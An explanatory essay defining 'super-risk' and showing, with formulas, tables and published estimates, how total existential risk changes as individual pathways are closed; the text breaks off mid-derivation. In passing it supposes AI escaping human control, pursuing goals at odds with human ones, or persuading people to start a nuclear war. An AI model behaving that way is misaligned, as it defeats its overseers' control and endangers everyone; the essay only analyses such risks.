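# Super-risk: why overall existential risk can stay high after some pathways to catastrophe are closed

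## What super-risk means

Super-risk is the state in which the overall probability of an existential catastrophe stays high even after people have closed one or more of the pathways to it. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

A world that had made engineered pandemics impossible could still face high existential risk. Software in every DNA-printing machine might block dangerous sequences, factories might produce new vaccines within days, and ultraviolet lamps in public buildings might kill any pathogens that got through. This would be an enormous achievement, but people's safety would still depend on all the remaining threats, including thousands of nuclear warheads and companies' AI systems that may prove impossible to control. There may also be threats that nobody has thought of. A list of dangers to humanity written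 in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, and today's list is probably incomplete too.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In an early and influential definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (*Existential Risks*, 2002). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. Greaves surveys the alternatives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and treats Ord's definition as essentially equivalent to the one Bostrom gave in 2013. Ord's definition doesn't need a separate clause for extinction, because extinction would also destroy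 humanity's potential.

The word "extinction" is inadequate partly because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the worry. The larger problem is that the word leaves out futures that look about as bad. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks with some exasperation what could be as bad as extinction. Greaves suggests that survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level for good, with advanced civilisation never returning, or that a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

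"Potential" turns out to be slippery, however. One might take it to mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading on a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is still there, so on this reading no catastrophe has occurred, which seems wrong. She therefore prefers to speak of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

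E[V; p] − E[V; p_C] > α × (E[V; p] − E[V; p_X]).

V is the value of the future, and p is the set of probabilities that present evidence supports. The subscripts mark those probabilities on the supposition that C happens, or that X happens, where X is immediate and painless extinction. The supposition should include what C would cause, but not what C would merely be evidence for. The fraction α is large; Greaves mentions 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units and immediate extinction would leave none. With α at 50%, any event that leaves an expected value below 50 units meets the condition. The dictatorship easily does, even counting the small chance of escape. Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent.

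For super-risk, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, with "potential" read in this probabilistic way. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that any definition in terms of lost value ties the field to one group's values. The objection has some force, because some people hold that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that they could regard a peaceful extinction as no loss while dreading a permanent dystopia. They could therefore judge two worlds with the same overall probability of catastrophe very differently. I don't think any definition avoids this problem, but one can state which outcomes one is counting.

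### Pathways and the total

A pathway is one causal route to an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one for AI. A hazardous process has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, and attempts to intervene fail. A civilisation-scale disaster follows, and then whatever might have preserved or restored humanity also fails. Each step needs its own argument, since evidence for one is not evidence for the next. At several points, a safeguard, called a barrier, must fail before the process can continue. Closing a pathway means reducing the probability of catastrophe by that route to zero or nearly zero, and one strong barrier may be enough. The idea of super-risk is based on the paper's caution that one must also examine the alternative routes, and any weaknesses they share, before saying anything about overall risk.

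Some pathways to catastrophe develop gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative kind, in which many local disruptions weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Such a pathway has no single event to prevent, so it is hard to say what closing it would involve.

The boundaries between pathways are also somewhat arbitrary. Engineered pandemics could count as one pathway or as three (a state weapons programme, a terrorist group and a laboratory accident). Pathways overlap, too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP, in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026), that an out-of-control AI could spread new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war. In the world without engineered pandemics, such an AI could still cause a catastrophe by the second route.

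Total risk is the probability that at least one pathway ends in existential catastrophe within a stated period. It matters more than the number of open pathways, because dividing the same pathways more finely raises their number without changing the total risk.

When people close a pathway, the resulting fall in total risk is the marginal reduction. The remaining risk is what is left, including the danger from pathways nobody has identified. There is super-risk if the remaining risk is still high. There is no agreed threshold for "high", and people disagree a great deal about how large the total risk is to begin with. Ord puts it at one in six for the coming century, while his reviewer notes that treating the thin evidence more sceptically could give one in 1,000. Someone who accepts the lower figure might deny that the world could ever have had super-risk, or might argue that even one in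 1,000 is high when everything is at stake.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A person who says "we stopped the pandemics, but we are not safe" could mean at least three things.

The weak claim is that other pathways to catastrophe remain open. Supporting it requires a credible account of just one such pathway, and hardly any numbers. Because the claim is nearly always true, we can learn little from it about whether closing a pathway was worthwhile. It would still be true if total risk had fallen by 99%.

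The strong claim is that total risk is almost unchanged after a pathway is closed. Supporting it requires estimates of total risk before and after, or at least good reason to think that the closed pathway contributed very little or that another risk grew enough to offset the reduction. Such estimates are hard to obtain because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species*, the events in question have either had a very low probability historically or never happened, so they are deeply uncertain.

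*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) comes close to the strong claim from the other direction, by adding a risk rather than removing one. It considers a hypothetical world in which humans, helped by narrowly skilled machines, have already driven the risk from biotechnology to a very high level. A superintelligence then appears that would by itself make catastrophe almost certain. The total risk barely rises, because it was already close to 1, the maximum for a probability. Removing the superintelligence would therefore barely lower the total, which is the strong claim. But this result depends entirely on the example's assumption that the other risk is already enormous.

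The strong claim can fail badly when the numbers are less extreme. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay contest entry, estimates a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. It attributes about half of that chance to humans losing control of such a system. If the estimate is right, solving the control problem and changing nothing else would roughly halve the danger from AGI. The weak claim would hold because other routes to catastrophe would remain, but the danger would not be almost unchanged, as the strong claim requires. I would still call the remaining 6% high. Super-risk therefore does not require the strong claim, since the total risk can fall a long way and still be unacceptable.

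The belief claim is that people think total risk has fallen further than it has. To establish it, one would have to ask people about total risk before and after some success, and compare their answers with a defensible estimate. Asking only about pandemics would not be enough, since people may be right about those. The belief claim is independent of the weak and strong claims. People might know that nuclear war is still possible, or they might believe that the danger has fallen by nine-tenths when it has fallen by half. They might also underestimate how far the risk has fallen. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), the risk analyst James Hammitt says that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, which could as easily produce too much alarm as too little.

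### The standing of the term

"Super-risk" is not an established term. No published work seems to use it in this sense, and it may mean something different elsewhere. The idea is older than the word, and several writers have versions of it.

Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. That danger would remain even if the machine were obedient. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* goes much further, tracing almost all catastrophic risks to the same "generator functions", underlying conditions that keep producing dangers. It accepts that people might slow the risks one at a time, but not that this would be enough. Total risk could stay high even if this sweeping claim about shared causes were false. Ord calls the opposite condition,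 in which total risk is low and stays low, existential security.

The nearest established term is probably systemic risk, which concerns harm that arises through the connections within a system. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* gives the example of an extreme solar storm that knocks out electricity over a wide area, which then causes further failures. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* similarly argues that existential outcomes may come from interactions between processes that look unremarkable in isolation. Such interactions can keep total risk high, but so can several unrelated dangers, so super-risk can exist without systemic risk. Still, talking about pathways can lead people to picture each threat as separate from the rest, and Cremer and Kemp criticise this threat-by-threat model as simplistic.

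If nearly all of the danger came from nuclear war, a world that had eliminated engineered pandemics would be in a state of super-risk, but it could leave that state by closing the nuclear pathway too. Closing any single pathway would not be enough if the danger were spread over many.

### When two totals are comparable

The total risk before and after a closure can be compared only if the period and the definition of catastrophe stay the same. Published figures that look alike often differ in both. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at one in ten over a century, including collapse and dystopia. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, whom AFP also quotes, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If a 10% risk per decade continued unchanged for a century, it would come to about 65%. The essay's 12% is different again, because it is conditional on someone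 developing AGI by 2070.

Whether a measure appears to work can depend on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Suppose governments build shelters in which a few thousand people could outlast almost any disaster. Someone who counts only extinction will report a large fall in total risk, while someone who also counts permanent collapse may report hardly any if the survivors could never rebuild. Both can be right about the shelters, but they disagree about the total because they are measuring different things.

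The term "x-risk" can cause a related confusion. It is the usual abbreviation for existential risk, but Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction by AI. His meaning is clear within the essay, but a reader who uses one of its figures elsewhere may mistake the probability of extinction by AI for the total probability of existential catastrophe.

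Estimates of total risk can change when the evidence does, so a higher estimate doesn't always mean that the risk has risen. Greaves similarly distinguishes the moment when a dictatorship becomes permanent from the later moment when people find out that it has, and only the earlier one is the catastrophe. Suppose engineered pandemics become impossible, and within a year scientists discover a new way for humanity to perish. Their estimate of the total may go up even though the world has become safer. To find out how much making engineered pandemics impossible reduced the risk, they would have to recalculate the old total with the new danger included.

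## How the risks of separate pathways combine

To recalculate the total risk, people need a rule for combining the probabilities of separate pathways. Adding them fails when they are large, since three pathways of 50% each would total 150%. The correct calculation starts with the probability of surviving each pathway.

### One pathway is enough

Humanity gets through a period safely only if it gets past every pathway. Let p₁ be the probability that the first pathway would end in existential catastrophe if nothing else got there first, and let p₂, p₃ and so on be the same for the others. Humanity gets past the first with probability 1 − p₁. If the pathways are independent, meaning that the outcome of one would not change the odds on another, these chances of survival multiply, as the chances of heads do in separate coin tosses. Total risk is whatever remains:

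total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

This is an OR structure, because catastrophe needs only the first pathway or the second or any other.

Closing pathway i sets pᵢ to zero, so its factor becomes 1 and drops out. Write S for the probability of surviving all the other pathways. Humanity's chance of survival rises from (1 − pᵢ) × S to S, and the difference is the marginal reduction:

marginal reduction = pᵢ × S.

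Closing a pathway helps only in futures where it is the only one that would have led to catastrophe. In all other futures, either humanity would have been safe anyway or another pathway still leads to catastrophe.

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses the same product to estimate the fraction of civilisations that survive N independent threats. For each threat, it treats every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. Before any evidence is considered, a civilisation's chance of surviving all N threats is therefore 1 in 2ᴺ, or about one in 1,000 for ten threats. This result depends on how the threats are counted. Counting engineered pandemics as three threats instead of one would divide the estimated chance of survival by four, even though the actual risk would be the same. Probabilities based on evidence about each pathway avoid this problem, because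 splitting a pathway into narrower ones gives each a smaller probability of catastrophe and leaves the product unchanged.

### Every barrier on a pathway must fail

Within a single pathway, by contrast, catastrophe requires every barrier to fail (an AND structure), so the probabilities of failure multiply. Suppose someone is certain to release an engineered virus, which can cause a catastrophe only by getting past DNA screening, vaccines and ultraviolet lamps. If these barriers fail with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%, the pathway's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%. Halving any of the three figures would halve the 4%. A barrier that never failed would close the pathway, however likely the others were to fail.

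The figure for each barrier has to be the probability that it fails given that the earlier barriers have failed. An attacker clever enough to get around the screening may also be clever enough to design a virus that resists vaccines. Multiplying failure rates measured separately under ordinary conditions can therefore make a pathway look much safer than it is.

*Compound existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats an example from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on the runway of an airport where airlines had been forced to reroute planes after a terrorist attack at another airport. The airport was so congested that planes could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes. The attack had therefore disabled a barrier that would normally have prevented the collision.

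The entry mainly covers catastrophes that need two or more distinct events. If two independent events each have a 30% chance and are fatal only in combination, the risk is 9%. Preventing either event removes all 9 points, so two teams could each truthfully claim to be able to remove the entire risk, and their claims would add up to twice the total. In OR structures, where any one pathway is enough to cause catastrophe, the benefits of closing each pathway on its own add up to less than the total risk.

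### Three worked examples

The table shows the total risk from three independent pathways as people close them one after another.

| Probability of each pathway | All open | One closed | Two closed | All closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 9.75% | 5% | 0% |

If three independent pathways each have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, closing the first lowers the total risk by 12.5 percentage points, closing the second by 25, and closing the third by 50. The reductions grow because each closure doubles the chance of survival, and doubling adds more when that chance is already large. Judging the whole effort by its first closure would therefore badly underestimate its value.

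If three pathways each carry a 5% risk, closing them one after another lowers the total risk by about 4.5, 4.75 and 5 percentage points. A closure therefore has nearly the same effect whether it comes first or last, and adding the three risks together gives nearly the right total.

If one pathway has a 10% risk and another has a 90% risk, the total risk is 91%. Closing the 10% pathway lowers the total by 1 percentage point, to 90%, while closing the 90% pathway lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. The larger danger is only nine times as probable, but closing it reduces the total risk 81 times as much because humanity is also nine times as likely to survive the remaining pathway.

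### How large the risks must be for this to matter

Ord works through similar cases in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. He imagines four independent risks of 50%, which give a total risk of about 94%. Halving all four lowers the total only to 68%. Halving them again lowers it to 41%, a slightly larger fall, even though each risk changes by half as much. Ord explains that at high levels of risk, the catastrophes overlap so much that the outcome is overdetermined. Early progress removes some of this overlap, so later progress has more effect.

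*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) finds that people dividing a fixed budget among several independent risks spread the money too evenly. One of its examples has two catastrophes, with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of survival of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. The smaller increase helps more because the overall chance is the product of the two probabilities, and going from 4% to 9% more than doubles it, while going from 40% to 80% only doubles it.

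The philosopher Adam Elga, who co-wrote the paper, presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum and posted an illustration in which risks of 98%, 91% and 57% leave humanity a 0.08% chance of survival. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, questioned whether the effect matters in practice. He thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%, in which case one can simply add up the reductions in each risk. Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord says so too.

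Grilo replied that the risks don't even have to be that small, and that 10% is low enough. Suppose two risks, r₁ and r₂, fall by amounts d₁ and d₂. The chance of survival rises by

(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂.

If neither risk is above 10%, the two brackets lie between 0.9 and 1, and the last term is tiny for small reductions. The gain is then close to d₁ + d₂. Elga tested this by comparing small, equal reductions in two risks. With survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, reducing the larger risk does 10% more good than reducing the smaller one. With 80% and 99%, it does about 24% more. He concluded that the difference is modest when survival probabilities are above 90%.

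Grilo is right for two risks, but the formula multiplies a reduction in one risk by the chance of surviving all the others, and many modest risks can make that chance small. With ten independent pathways of 10% each, total risk is about 65%, and the chance of surviving any given nine is about 39%. Closing one pathway therefore lowers the total by about 4 percentage points rather than 10. Simple addition can be badly wrong even when every individual risk meets Grilo's 10% limit.

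The ten-pathway case doesn't undermine Elga's concession. He was comparing two interventions, and the chance of surviving everything else reduces the value of both by the same factor. Many other dangers can make the benefit of closing any one pathway disappointingly small without changing which one is best to close.

### When the total stays almost the same

If the pathways are independent, closing one reduces total risk by pᵢ × (1 − R), where pᵢ is the probability of catastrophe through that pathway and R is the risk that remains after it is closed. This reduction is small compared with the total only if the closed pathway was a small share of the danger or the remaining risk is very high. Anyone who says that total risk is "largely unchanged" should therefore say which of these two claims they are making.

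Suppose "largely unchanged" means that the total falls by less than a tenth. If the remaining risk is 50%, the closed pathway must have had a probability below about 11%, and if the remaining risk is 1%, below about 0.11%. If the remaining risk is above 90%, the condition always holds, even if the closed pathway was certain to end in catastrophe. Elga's illustration is an example of this last case. Closing the 98% risk would lower the total from 99.9% to 96.1%, and closing either of the others would lower it by much less.

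Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that one mistake people make when valuing the reduction of a single risk is to ignore the other risks, which he calls background risk. If there is a 1% chance of a fatal pandemic in 2030 and, for those who survive, a 99% chance of a fatal AI disaster in 2040, eliminating the pandemic risk raises the chance of surviving both dangers from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. Without the AI risk, it would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain 100 times as large.

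*High risk, low reward* concludes that pessimism about existential risk lowers the value of reducing it, which is the opposite of what many people would expect. The conclusion fits a single reduction made while the other risks remain, but it is less persuasive as an objection to a programme that closes many pathways. In the example with three risks of 50%, the first closure lowers total risk by 12.5 percentage points, but closing all three lowers it by 87.5, an average of about 29 each. Total risk also leaves out timing. If the pandemic would have struck in 2030, eliminating it gives people ten more years, even if the AI disaster follows.

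### Pathways that overlap or exclude one another

So far the pathways have been independent. In general, for two pathways A and B,

total risk = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

where P(A and B) covers the futures in which either pathway would have been enough without the other. Closing A lowers the total by P(A) − P(A and B), so overlap makes a closure less useful.

In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord illustrates this with a 10% risk and a 20% risk, considering the two extremes and the independent case between them.

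| Relationship between the risks | Total risk | Fall if the 10% risk closes | Fall if the 20% risk closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% risk occurs only where the 20% risk does | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Independent | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| The two never coincide | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |

The total is lowest when the risks overlap completely. Eliminating the 10% risk then does not reduce the total, because the other catastrophe would have happened in all the same futures. If the risks never coincide, the total is higher, and eliminating either one lowers it by that risk's full probability. Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to have some positive correlation, partly because a major war could raise many of them at once.

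Risks can also be negatively correlated. A long war that wrecked the world's chip factories might make a nuclear catastrophe more likely and an AI catastrophe less likely. Closing the nuclear pathway would then reduce the total risk by more than the independent formula predicts, because an AI catastrophe would be less likely in the futures where a nuclear one had been prevented. The higher the risks are, the less negatively correlated they can be. Two pathways with a 50% risk each could be mutually exclusive, but three could not, because their probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

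Overlap between pathways can matter even when every risk is small. If three pathways each carry a 5% risk, and all three would lead to catastrophe in exactly the same futures, total risk is 5%. It stays at 5% until all three pathways are closed, when it falls to zero. Grilo's argument for adding small reductions therefore depends on the risks being independent as well as small.

Even a formula that allows for overlap assumes that closing one pathway leaves the others unchanged. Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate how long patients would live if one cause of death disappeared. *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) points out that disabling one risk will generally alter the rest, because they share biological pathways or depend on the same systems of the body. The data come from patients exposed to all the risks, so researchers have to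 assume that the data still apply when one risk is removed. Estimates of existential risk depend even more on this kind of assumption, because medical statisticians can learn from records of many deaths, while there is no record of human extinction.

### Ord's estimates, one closure at a time

Ord's table gives his estimates for the coming century. If the risks are independent, the formula gives a total of 17.8%, slightly above the one in six (16.7%) that he reports. His figures are rough, so rounding could explain the gap, and some positive correlation between the risks would also lower the total. The table below starts from 17.8% and shows what the total would be if one pathway were closed and all the others stayed open.

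| Pathway | Ord's estimate | Total after closing it | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 8.7% | 9.1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 15.0% | 2.8 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 15.0% | 2.8 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 16.2% | 1.7 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% | 0.08 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% | 0.08 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% | 0.08 |
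| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% | 0.008 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% | 0.008 |

"Unaligned AI" roughly means AI that pursues goals at odds with human ones, though Ord doesn't make clear whether the figure also covers people deliberately misusing AI. The other human-caused risks include permanent dystopia, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments.

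Ending the existential danger from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and every natural disaster in the table would remove five of the nine rows, but lower the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point, to 17.6%. This is a simple case of super-risk. Since the remaining risk is far below 90%, the total on Ord's figures stays high because the closed pathways were a small share of the danger.

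By contrast, closing the AI pathway roughly halves the total, from 17.8% to 8.7%. Fodor (2020), in a critical response to the book, describes Ord as attributing roughly ten of the seventeen points to unaligned AI. The formula gives a reduction of 9.1 points because in some of the futures where AI would have been fatal, another catastrophe would have been fatal too.

Closing the four largest pathways in order would reduce the total risk from 17.8% to 8.7%, 5.6%, 2.3% and then 0.3%. Closing engineered pandemics lowers the total by 3.1 points if the AI pathway is already closed, compared with 2.8 points if it is still open. Returns therefore increase here too, but much less than with 50% risks. One of the four closures is unrealistic, because people can hardly close an unforeseen pathway before discovering it. Closing everything except the unforeseen dangers would leave a risk of about 3.3%.

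Ord says that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and closing that pathway could reduce the total risk by 3 to 27 percentage points. Yet the total after closing it is 8.7% in every case, because the remaining risk doesn't depend on how dangerous the closed pathway was. To know whether they are safe now, people who have closed a pathway need good estimates of the remaining risks, but not of the risk they removed.

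One can also read the table as little more than a ranking of pathways by probability. A ranking is enough to identify the best single pathway to close, since with independent pathways it is always the most probable one, but establishing super-risk requires knowing how high the remaining risk is.

His estimates also assume that humanity will make considerable efforts to reduce the risks. Without that effort, he thinks, the total would be about twice as high. The figures therefore already include some of the benefit of future prevention. A table that assumed no new effort would show larger risks and, for at least some pathways, larger gains from closing them.

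In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reconsiders four of the risks. He judges that the risk from climate change has fallen and the risk from nuclear war has risen, with mixed changes for pandemics and AI. Even tripling the nuclear figure in his original table would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the total. But the independent formula may understate the importance of such a rise, because it counts only the catastrophes that nuclear war would cause directly and ignores any effect on the other risks.

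### The forecasting tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from several of the same dangers. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

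The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. Combined as independent risks, these come to 0.46%, less than half of the 1% total. Other causes may make up some of the difference. The figures can also differ because the median forecaster on AI may not be the median forecaster on nuclear war, so medians for separate causes need not combine into the median total.

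One can estimate the effect of closing each pathway alone by treating the unexplained part of each total as another independent pathway. For the superforecasters, closing the AI pathway lowers the total from 1% to 0.62%, closing nuclear war lowers it to 0.93%, and closing engineered pathogens only to 0.99%. The domain experts put the risk from nuclear war at 0.55% and, according to the wiki page *Toby Ord*, the risk from AI at 3%. Closing AI therefore lowers their total from 6% to 3.1%, while closing nuclear war lowers it to 5.5%.

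Closing the AI pathway has the largest effect in both groups' estimates, as it does in Ord's, but the estimates differ sharply on the other pathways. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters' medians make nuclear war about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. The comparison is imperfect because Ord's figures cover more than extinction and run to about 2120. Sienicki and Sienicki note that estimates may also disagree because of different assumptions about safeguards or misuse. For this reason, combining the AI figure from one source with the nuclear figure from another would produce a total that matches nobody's view.

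The tournament's numbers also warrant caution. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this, though the effect on them is unknown. A version of the study has since appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, but the forecasts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say about AI now.

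Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear war. This correlation between opinions doesn't show that the catastrophes would coincide, but it affects how someone who is unsure whom to believe should combine the risks. Suppose one camp gives each of two independent risks a 20% chance, the other gives each of them zero, and a reader trusts both camps equally. She puts each risk at 10%, and the independent formula would give her a total of 19%. But the first camp's total is 36% and the second's is zero, so hers should be 18%. Closing one of the risks lowers her total to 10%, a drop of 8 points rather than 9. The effect is small here, but it grows as the camps' estimates diverge.

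On the superforecasters' estimates, closing the engineered-pathogen pathway leaves total existential risk almost unchanged, while on Ord's it removes about a sixth of the total. The superforecasters' estimate of total risk is still far lower than Ord's.

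## How remaining risk accumulates over time

Ord's estimates and the tournament's both cover roughly a century. Over a longer period, a pathway that stays open has more chances to end in catastrophe, so the benefit of closing one depends heavily on how far ahead people look.

### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. If the rate is 0.2% a year, humanity has a 0.2% chance of dying out this year and, if it survives, another 0.2% chance next year.

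Adding the probabilities of separate pathways over a century gives too high a total, because two catastrophes may both be on course to happen in that time. They are very unlikely to arrive on the same day, though, so over short intervals the overlap almost vanishes and the hazard rates of separate pathways simply add. Three pathways at 0.2% a year each have a combined rate of 0.6%. If the combined rate h stays constant, then over t years

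total risk = 1 − e^(−ht),

where e is about 2.718, and humanity survives for 1/h years on average.

| Pathways open | Combined rate per year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.6% | 45% | 99.8% | 167 years |
| Two | 0.4% | 33% | 98.2% | 250 years |
| One | 0.2% | 18% | 86.5% | 500 years |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | No limit |

Closing the first pathway lowers the risk over the next century from 45% to 33%, which most people would consider a great success. The same closure lowers the risk over 1,000 years only from 99.8% to 98.2%, which sounds like a failure, even though it raises expected survival by half, from 167 to 250 years.

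The 1,000-year figure doesn't reflect delay, since it counts a catastrophe in year 50 the same as one in year 950. Because it is so close to 100%, it is also easy to miss that the chance of surviving the millennium rises about sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.8%. The 100-year figure excludes everything after the first century, even though the danger continues.

Expected survival time does take delay into account, but a few very long histories pull the average upwards. With two pathways open, there is a 63% chance that humanity perishes before the expected 250 years are up, and a 50% chance that it perishes within 173 years. The average also depends on the assumption that the hazard rate never changes, especially in the distant future, where that assumption is hardest to justify.

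As with the large one-period risks in the previous section, each pathway closed achieves more than the one before. The first closure adds 83 years to expected survival, the second adds 250, and the third removes the limit on it.

### What a cure for cancer would change

Demographers study a similar problem, because a person who escapes one cause of death remains exposed to the others. In *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, Keyfitz (1977) estimated that a cure would prevent 350,000 deaths in the United States in its first year and lower the death rate by nearly 18%. But he found that it would add only 2.265 years, or about 3%, to life expectancy, based on the death rates of American men in 1964.

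Keyfitz named the puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. One can argue that curing cancer would prevent the 18% of deaths it causes, or that it would prevent none in the long run, since everyone dies of something. He answered that the benefit depends on how long the people saved from cancer live before something else kills them. If a cure saved 30,000 people in one month, only about 24 of them would die of another cause that month. Over the years, though, more of them would reach the ages at which heart disease is common. Eliminating tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth had lengthened life much more noticeably than curing cancer would, because those causes killed younger people.

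To measure the effect, Keyfitz used a quantity H, which is roughly the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age. If l(a) is the fraction of people who survive to age a,

H = −∫ l(a) ln l(a) da / ∫ l(a) da.

H would be 0 if everyone died at the same age, and 1 if the death rate were the same at every age. For American men it was about 0.33 in 1930 and 0.21 in 1964. Medicine had removed many of the causes that kill the young, and the remaining causes mostly killed old people, so each new cure added less to life expectancy than earlier ones had.

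The analogy with existential risk fails here. Curing cancer adds little to life expectancy because people's risk of dying from other causes rises steeply as they age. If death rates didn't rise with age, eliminating the cause of 18% of deaths would raise life expectancy by about 22%, not 3%. With constant hazard rates, successive closures bring increasing returns, whereas Keyfitz found diminishing returns. The analogy would be much better if humanity's hazard rate also rose over time, perhaps because each new generation of technology was more dangerous than the last. The remaining pathways would then become more dangerous during the time gained by closing one.

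Keyfitz also had to assume that the causes of death were independent. But he thought that people saved from cancer would probably be more prone than average to heart disease and other illnesses, so he regarded his already small figure as an upper limit. He added that if cancer and heart disease are both manifestations of ageing cells, medicine should target ageing itself.

### State risks and step risks

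A constant hazard rate describes some dangers better than others. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition lasts, from step risks, which attach to a single transition. The danger from asteroids is a state risk. Until humanity can deflect them, the chance that one will have hit the Earth grows with each year that passes. Creating the first superintelligent machine might be a step risk, if the danger ends once people get through the transition safely.

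Suppose humanity faces a step risk of 10% and, separately, a state risk of 0.1% a year. Over 100 years the total risk is 18.6%, and closing either pathway roughly halves it. Over 1,000 years the total is 67%. Closing the step risk lowers it only to 63%, while closing the state risk lowers it to 10%. The two pathways therefore matter about equally over a century, but the state risk matters far more over a millennium.

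The distinction also affects how fast people should move. They have a reason to end a state risk quickly, because every year of exposure adds to the total risk. Hurrying through a step has no benefit in itself and may make the step more dangerous.

Many real dangers have features of both. The invention of nuclear weapons was a single event, but it created a state risk that lasts as long as the weapons do. People also disagree about which kind of risk AI poses. If researchers could solve AI control once and for all, the danger would end with the transition. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who works on AI, doubts that they can in a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of one of Thorstad's papers. He expects a chance of AI systems escaping control in every century for as long as those systems are much more intelligent than people. If he is right, getting through the first century of advanced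 AI would not close the pathway.

### The value of one safer century

Thorstad's argument about the value of reducing existential risk starts from a model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. As he sets it out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), every century that humanity survives has the same value v, the risk of catastrophe in every century is r, and every catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the future is then

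v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r.

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one in expectation, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

Now suppose that people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If it survives, it gains the value of this century plus the expected value of all the later ones, which together come to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

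f × r × v/r = fv.

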